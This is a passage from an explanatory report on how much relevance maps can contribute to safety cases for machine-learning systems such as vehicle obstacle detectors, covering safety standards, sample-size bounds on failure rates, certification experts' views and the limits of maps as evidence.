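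After deployment, the same statistics can help detect changes. When Chapagai and colleagues ran DenseNet-121 on Stanford data, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings. For the transformer, concentration rose for some findings and fell for others. A shift in the maps can be a reason to check the network, but it doesn't show whether the network has become less reliable.

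In *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, Iriarte, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues (2026) monitored attributions in simulated port surveillance, including attacks on vessels and scenes with too many obstacles. They conclude that the method balances detecting irregular behaviour with making it understandable, although it needs more powerful hardware. Slow methods such as occlusion may be impractical for a monitor that runs continuously.

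### What a clean set of maps leaves open

Suppose again that pixel 1 shows the obstacle and pixel 2 shows the tag. Compare OR with a correct detector whose score is x₁. On images without the tag, both detectors give the same scores, and Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the same maps: (0, 0) for an empty road and (1, 0) for an obstacle. All the relevance falls on the obstacle, as an assessor would hope. But if the tag appears on an empty road, OR raises a false alarm and the correct detector doesn't, a difference that no number of maps from untagged images can reveal.

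Random sampling helps only if the sample is large enough. If one image in 100 contains the tag, a random set of 100 maps has a 37% chance of including no tagged image. With 300 maps, the chance is still 5%. Somebody must then recognise the tag as a problem. Other faults, such as a blurred background or a scanner's effect on the whole image, may not look like problems. A manual inspection missed the aeroplane network's border strips even though the maps marked them.

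If a map highlights a suspicious part of an image, the assessor can alter that part and run the network on the altered images to confirm or refute the fault. If none of the maps look suspicious, the assessor has nothing specific to alter and test, so the maps cannot show that the network has no shortcuts.

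## Deciding what a map contributes to a safety case

A developer may include relevance maps in a safety case, even though maps that show no shortcut can't rule one out. The assessor then has to decide which of the safety case's claims the maps support, and how strongly. That depends on what safety standards require and how much a map of one image can help meet those requirements.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

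A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a record, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

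When a safety case uses a heat map as evidence, the weak part is usually the argument connecting the map to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that an obstacle detector will keep working if one pixel dies, and submits an Integrated Gradients map with all the relevance on the obstacle. The unstated argument is that a network with such a map will still work after losing a pixel. This doesn't follow, because AND and OR have the same map, (0.5, 0.5), but only OR still works with a dead pixel.

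Engineers divide the checking of a system into verification and validation. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) summarises verification as "Did we build the item right?" and validation as "Did we build the right item?" Suppose the specification requires a warning when both pixels are white. AND does that, so it passes verification. If real obstacles sometimes cover only one pixel, the specification is wrong and AND fails validation.

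EASA notes that the meanings of "verification" and "validation" vary between fields. In structural engineering, verification means checking the mathematics of a computer model against a reference model, and validation means measuring how well the model fits empirical data. An assessor who reads that a developer has "validated" a network should therefore ask what it was validated against.

Certification is a separate step, in which an independent body checks whether a product or company meets the requirements of a standard.

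### What the standards require in late 2026

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) outlines the procedure. The developer identifies situations that could injure or kill people and assesses the risk of each. For particularly dangerous situations, the developer must use additional methods to avoid systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design. For random faults, such as a failing component, the developer must show that the probability of failure stays below a permitted maximum. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the strictest of four levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation, and the mildest requires fewer than one per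 100,000 hours.

A wrong classification is normally a systematic error, because the network makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image. The limits for random faults therefore don't apply to it directly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard in road vehicles, where every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. According to Fresz and colleagues, the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. This recommendation is the clearest basis for using relevance maps in the road standards. Developers can also make the result of the analysis a pass/fail criterion, though someone still has to choose that criterion.

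A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), is specific to AI in series-production road vehicles. It addresses causes of unsafe behaviour, including shortcomings in an AI system's outputs. Its abstract lists safety requirements, data quality and completeness, architectural measures that control failures, verification and validation, and the evidence for an assurance argument. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, work on a separate report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 began in June 2026, so developers don't yet have worked examples from ISO.

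The two older standards are under revision. IEC registered the final draft of part 2 of the third edition of IEC 61508 in May 2026 and lists 13 November as the close of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. IEC says the third edition will clarify how the standard treats AI. Under the draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, one class of AI software falls under IEC 61508 alone, while another must also meet a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC still listed part 3 of that document, which contains examples, as a project after a vote closed in April 2026. For ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* was a working draft in mid-2026, and the 2018 edition remains in force.

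In its 2024 concept paper for aviation, EASA includes saliency maps in a list of possible methods for explaining individual outputs, which it describes as illustrative for now. EASA asks applicants to identify everyone besides the end users who needs explanations, including engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. These explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect leftover bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour.

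The concept paper makes explainability depend on learning assurance, meaning the controls on data, training and testing that give confidence in a network's performance. EASA considers explainability impractical without that confidence, so a developer can't offer maps in place of test results. The same chapter also sets objectives that don't involve maps. The system should indicate the level of confidence in each output, monitor whether its inputs stay within the operating domain and record the results.

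This guidance isn't yet binding. EASA's first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, are dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released for comment a new draft of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

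EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots among the high-risk uses. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deploying organisations to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examined a draft with nearly the same wording. It concluded that the draft arguably created no duty to provide explanations in the computer-science sense, and that it left the technical meaning of interpretability open.

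The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament passed amendments postponing them (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

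The delay is partly due to missing standards. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 there was only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so a developer can't yet point to one that specifies how much explanation is enough.

### What has to connect a map to a safety claim

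Suppose the safety case for an obstacle detector claims that, in daylight on dry roads, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 obstacles and a miss doesn't cause serious injury. This claim specifies an operating domain, a failure rate and a severity. A relevance map describes only one output for one image, so to connect the map to the claim, an assessor needs several intermediate results that the map doesn't provide.

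The map has to be faithful to the network, and checking this requires the tests described earlier. Even a faithful map doesn't show whether the output was right. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may still have based its answer on the pedestrian, and a faithful map would then highlight the pedestrian, just as a person would expect.

The result also has to carry over to other images. Take two dim pictures of the same obstacle and assume, as before, that the AND detector reports an obstacle when its score exceeds 0.5:

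| Image | AND score | Report | Integrated Gradients map, black baseline | Map divided by its largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.6 | Obstacle | (0.3, 0.3) | (1, 1) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | No obstacle | (0.2, 0.2) | (1, 1) |

The heat maps in the last column are identical, but the detector warns the driver in only one case. The brightness of the scene has crossed the decision threshold, which the map does not show.

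Conventional software testers generalise from single cases by sorting inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, testing a few from each class and assuming that the rest behave in the same way. An expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues called this the uniformity hypothesis. The expert also mentioned the competent programmer hypothesis, that a skilled programmer doesn't produce completely unpredictable errors. Both hypotheses are doubtful for a trained network, because nobody wrote its decision rules by hand and it is hard to say which images form a class. In the example above, most people would put the two pictures in the same class.

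Severity depends on things outside the network, such as the vehicle's speed and whether a second sensor catches the error. Missing an obstacle may dent a bumper at walking speed but kill someone on a motorway. A false alarm may cause a dangerous stop. The AND and OR detectors can have the same map and fail in opposite ways, so the map doesn't even determine the type of harm.

Finally, a map has no pass mark, though a developer could set one, such as requiring the brightest point to fall on the target in at least 20% of images. On the brain scans described earlier, the same classifier would fail this test for pituitary tumours with Grad-CAM, which had a hit rate of 1.3%, and pass it with a method that combines two layers, which had a hit rate of 27.7%. Such a test therefore partly measures the mapping method, and the developer would still need separate evidence that networks above the mark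 are safer than networks below it.

A map also describes only one version of a network. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the system owner's control. Maps made before an update describe a network that the system no longer uses.

### How many images a failure rate needs

An assessor can calculate what a set of clean images says about the failure rate. Suppose the network fails on a proportion p of all images in the operating domain. The probability that n independent, randomly chosen images include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

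(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 images, p is 0.0295, so a developer who shows 100 images without a fault can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A network that fails on 2% of images would still show no faults in a set of 100 about 13% of the time.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 images with no failures, or about 47,400 with one. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. A camera that supplies ten images per second produces 36,000 per hour, which would mean between three and four wrong outputs per hour, although later images may correct many of them before the vehicle reacts.

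These numbers assume that the images are independent and that the person judging them recognises every fault. Maps seldom meet either condition. Neighbouring video frames are nearly copies of one another, and a reader can overlook a fault or fail to recognise it. The table shows how this weakens the result from 100 clean images:

| Conditions | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent images, every fault recognised | 3.0% |
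| Independent images, half of the faults recognised | 5.9% |
| Independent images, one fault in five recognised | 14.8% |
| Ten groups of ten near-identical frames, every fault recognised | 25.9% |

The second and third rows require an estimate of how often readers recognise a fault. Developers could obtain one by planting known faults among the images. Without that estimate, a set of maps in which readers found no faults gives no bound.

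The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the conditions in the sample. If fog makes up 1% of the operating domain, a random sample of 30,000 images includes about 300 with fog. If none of these produces a failure, the bound for fog alone is about 1%, a hundred times weaker than the overall figure. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in fog would take about 30,000 independent fog images.

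The maps contribute nothing to this calculation. If the developer knows what each image shows, a computer can compare the network's answers with the correct ones and count the errors. Looking at 30,000 maps for half a minute each would take 250 hours and give a less reliable count. Maps become useful when the network makes errors, because they may suggest what the images it got wrong have in common.

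A developer would need about 300 million test hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous operation on one vehicle, to show a rate below one failure per 100 million hours. Safety cases for such low rates must also rely on other arguments, for example that an independent sensor would have to fail at the same moment.

### What certification experts expect from maps

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 to find out whether people who work on certification expect explanation methods to help. They asked the experts about their use of these methods, both in general and in certification. Relevance maps were one of several kinds of method discussed. The team rated each expert's knowledge of certification and of AI explanations from 0 to 4, and excluded two further interviews because the participants knew too little about one of the subjects. Two researchers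 sorted the statements into themes.

The interviewed experts fell into two groups. One expected explanation methods to have little influence on certification. Some in this group thought certification would rely on other requirements instead, such as minimum performance figures. Others in the group thought the methods are not robust or comprehensive enough for complex systems, and never can be. Almost all the experts agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least not without user studies.

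The other camp included many who had used the methods successfully. They argued that explanations should be part of certification even without a numerical score, because certification exists to prevent harmful defects and explanations had helped them find defects early. But they considered explanations a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and they wanted human inspectors to remain involved.

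The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since neither thought that an explanation could show that a system is safe. Fresz and colleagues list "assurances about AI safety" among the uses with low potential. They list plausibility checks by developers, finding errors and understanding data better among those with high potential. For certification, the experts expected more from formal verification of specific properties, uncertainty estimates and AI systems that examine other AI systems.

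Two of the experts, both with the top rating for certification knowledge, raised a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but they have no procedure for checking whether the evidence is correct. They assume it describes the product accurately. That assumption is reasonable for a pressure test record, which is wrong only if somebody made a mistake or lied. But a relevance map can be wrong even if the manufacturer computed it honestly and followed the instructions.

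Suppose a standard required "a relevance map for each class, showing that the network uses relevant features". A developer could submit maps from Guided Backpropagation, which show clear outlines even when the network's weights are random. A certifier who checked only for conformity would accept them. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for preventing this. They doubt that manufacturers can guarantee that their maps are correct, given the state of the methods. If certifiers have to examine how the maps were made, they will need detailed knowledge of AI and explanation methods.

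One expert suggested that certification might have to change more fundamentally. Authorities could ask whether a system's use would reduce traffic deaths and injuries, instead of requiring each system to stay below a fixed threshold. Maps would then matter even less, because the evidence would be accident figures. The same expert and one other argued that standards bodies should not decide how much explanation the public is owed, since this is more a social question than a technical one.

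The study records the opinions of a small sample. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and all the participants came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similarly informed people would add little because the opinions converged. This may be true within the region, but the study can't show what certifiers elsewhere think. The argument about incorrect evidence doesn't depend on the sample, and a certification body can check for itself whether it has such a procedure.

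### When developer and assessor have different interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the parties have opposing interests. An engineer looking for faults in their own company's network is in a cooperative situation. The paper's main adversarial example is a bank that must explain a refused loan to an applicant who may want to challenge the decision. The bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest, whether or not it gives insight.

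A supplier who chooses the method, settings and examples has considerable freedom to shape the explanation an outsider receives. Bordt and colleagues argue that rules can't remove this freedom, because there is no single correct explanation an examiner could compare the supplier's against. At best, an examiner can check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. They conclude that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

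Their analysis concerns decisions about individual people, such as loans, university admissions and bail, and its technical part deals with tables of personal data. Product safety differs because a manufacturer whose vehicles hit obstacles faces recalls and lawsuits, so it shares the assessor's interest in finding faults. But the manufacturer also wants approval soon and at low cost. Its interests therefore only partly match the assessor's, and maps deserve more trust when engineers use them for internal debugging than when the company selects them for a submission.

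Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not the British standards body) reached a similar conclusion. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (January 2025) describes explanation methods as beneficial for research and for improving models in industry, but questions whether they can be used reliably in assessment procedures and consumer protection. Silicon Saxony's *bsi white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published* gives two of the reasons, which are that different methods disagree and that explanations can be manipulated. BSI's paper is partly aimed at experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act, so it may influence the missing standards.

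An assessor can reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the images and computing the maps independently. This requires access to the network, or at least to its outputs. With the same access, the assessor can cover a headlight, paste in a tag or darken a pixel, and measure how the output changes. The assessor can then use the maps to choose which tests to run, and the safety case can cite the results.

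### The case for including maps

The objections so far apply to using a map as proof that a system is safe. A map comes closer to supporting several other claims in a safety case.

A single example can disprove a general claim, but no number of examples can prove it. If a developer claims that a classifier recognises horses by their shape, one map that highlights a watermark can refute the claim, provided that edits to the image confirm the watermark's effect. In a safety case, this finding counts against both the claim that the network uses the right features and the claim that the training data are suitable.

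The way standards treat systematic errors also favours the second camp in the interviews. Nobody can measure the rate of design mistakes in advance, so IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require developers to use methods that reduce them. A documented search with relevance maps could be one such method, much as a design review is. The developer would have to record how many images the search covered, how they were chosen, which faults it found, and whether correcting the network removed them. A search that found and removed three shortcuts is better evidence than a folder of convincing pictures because it shows that the method can detect faults in this network, although it doesn't show that none remain.

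Plausibility checks have a similar role early in development. If the relevance in most images of pedestrians falls on the pavement, an engineer can investigate before the company spends money on road tests. The check takes little effort, and a false alarm does little harm because it only leads to an experiment. This may explain why the experts who had used explanations successfully wanted to keep them despite their known faults.

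Maps are best suited to investigating incidents. An investigator usually wants to know why the system produced a particular output for a particular image, which is what a map describes. Suppose a vehicle with the AND detector has hit an obstacle, and the recorded image is (1, 0). An Integrated Gradients map with a white baseline is (0, −1), which attributes the missing warning to pixel 2. The investigator changes pixel 2 to white, reruns the same network and gets a score of 1. This confirms that the detector would have reported the obstacle if pixel 2 had been white.

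The heat map doesn't explain why pixel 2 was black. The pixel may have died, which is a hardware fault, or the obstacle may have covered only half of the camera's view, in which case the fault lies in a specification that required two white pixels. To find out which happened, the investigator needs the frames from before and after the collision and a test of the camera. The investigator also can't compute the map unless the vehicle stored the image and the manufacturer kept the exact version of the network. Both have to be arranged before the first accident, so data recording is part of the safety case.

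How much an assessor has to trust a map also depends on whether someone independently verifies it. EASA (2026) sets out a similar principle for AI-based tools used by approved aviation organisations. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need to be qualified, meaning formally shown to be fit for the task. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

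The same principle applies to programs that produce heat maps. If an engineer independently checks every suspicious map by editing the image, an occasional wrong map wastes only time. A developer who presents maps as direct evidence is relying on them without verification, and should first have to show that the program produces accurate maps for this type of network.

### Which claims need which evidence

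The table applies these points to claims that could appear in the safety case for an obstacle detector. In each row, the evidence in the last column must be sufficient to support the claim even if the assessor ignores the map.

| Safety claim | What a map adds | Evidence needed besides |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 obstacles in its operating domain | Nothing to the estimate; may suggest what the missed obstacles have in common | About 30,000 independent test images without a miss, with enough from each important condition |
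| Slight changes to the image don't alter the output | The gradient indicates which changes to try | Formal verification for small networks; tests with realistic noise and lighting for large ones |
| The detector tolerates a dead pixel or a dirty lens | May indicate which areas to cover | Runs with the affected areas covered one at a time and together |
| The detector doesn't use a particular shortcut, such as a tag | A reason to suspect the tag | Many images with the tag erased, and many with it pasted in |
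| The detector uses no shortcuts at all | May find some; clean maps don't show that there are none | Tests on images from new sources; checks on how the data were collected; monitoring in service |
| The training data suit the task | May expose watermarks, borders and other artefacts | Records of where the data came from; a comparison with the conditions in the operating domain |
| The system recognises when it has left its operating domain | A change in typical maps can prompt a check | Tests of the input monitor with images from outside the domain |
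| Users will notice wrong outputs | Possibly a visible warning | Trials in which typical users see correct and incorrect outputs, with and without maps |
| A failure is unlikely to cause serious harm | Nothing | Hazard analysis; tests of the whole vehicle, including brakes and backup sensors |
| The manufacturer has found the cause of an incident | A hypothesis about which part of the image mattered | The recorded image and the exact network; a repeat run with the suspected cause removed; sensor records |
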